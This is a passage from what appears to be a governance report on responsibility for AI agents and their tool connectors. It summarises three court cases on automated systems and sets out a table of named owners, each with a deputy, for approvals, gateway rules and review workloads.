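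The vendor of the approver should be accountable for the accuracy of its published tests and for giving notice when it changes the model. If it gives notice and the firm doesn't repeat its own tests, the firm is responsible for the gap in testing.

### What courts have decided

Several court cases deal with harm or losses caused by automated systems. They turned on different questions.

| Case | What happened | What the decision turned on |
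|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | A chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip | Whether the airline had taken reasonable care that its website, including the chatbot, was accurate |
| *Quoine v. B2C2* (Singapore, 2020) | A trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange | What the programmer knew or believed, since the program followed fixed instructions |
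| *Mobley v. Workday* (United States, 2024) | A job applicant claimed that screening software discriminated against him | Whether employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to the vendor |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told the passenger. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, saying it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it hard for a firm to blame its own agent.

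In *Quoine*, the exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. Most of the judges rejected that argument because the programmer had not written the program to exploit such a mistake. Looking to the programmer's intent is harder with an agent built on a language model, since nobody writes down in advance what it will do in each situation.

The July 2024 *Workday* decision allowed the claim against the vendor to continue but did not find that the software discriminated. It matters for connector vendors because the judge accepted that a software company could be liable for a function its customers had handed over to it.

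These three cases offer some support for holding the deploying organisation responsible, and for looking at what the people behind a system knew. None of them concerned the approval of a connector, or an employee who approved an agent's tool call, and they don't settle how a court would divide responsibility among Owen, the reviewer and the IT operations manager.

### Decisions that need a named owner

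The rule that lets a salesperson run a lookup needs an owner, but each lookup doesn't need its own approver. Any decision that sets the terms for many later actions also needs an owner, as does any single action that could do lasting harm.

| Decision | Suitable owner | What the owner must be given |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a connector may be used | Security reviewer | The current list of tools, notice of every change, and the power to suspend the connector |
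| How staff may use the data | Data owner | A test showing that the software enforces the agreed limits, and regular counts of records read |
| The gateway's rules and prompts | IT operations manager | The budget and authority to change them, and the results of tests with planted requests |
| Use of an automated approver | A senior manager responsible for the possible losses | Its error rate on the firm's own kinds of calls, a cap on damage, and notice of model changes |
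| One email, payment or export | The person who knows the task | The exact effect on the screen, time to check it, and a refusal that stops the action |
| The number of reviews per person | Head of security | Figures on the queue, and the authority to add staff or pause new requests |

Each owner also needs a deputy for absences and a way to record an objection. A reviewer who has only 90 seconds should be able to choose "not reviewed" instead of "approved" or "refused". The request then goes to the head of security, who can refuse it, accept the risk under their own name, or find someone with time to review it.
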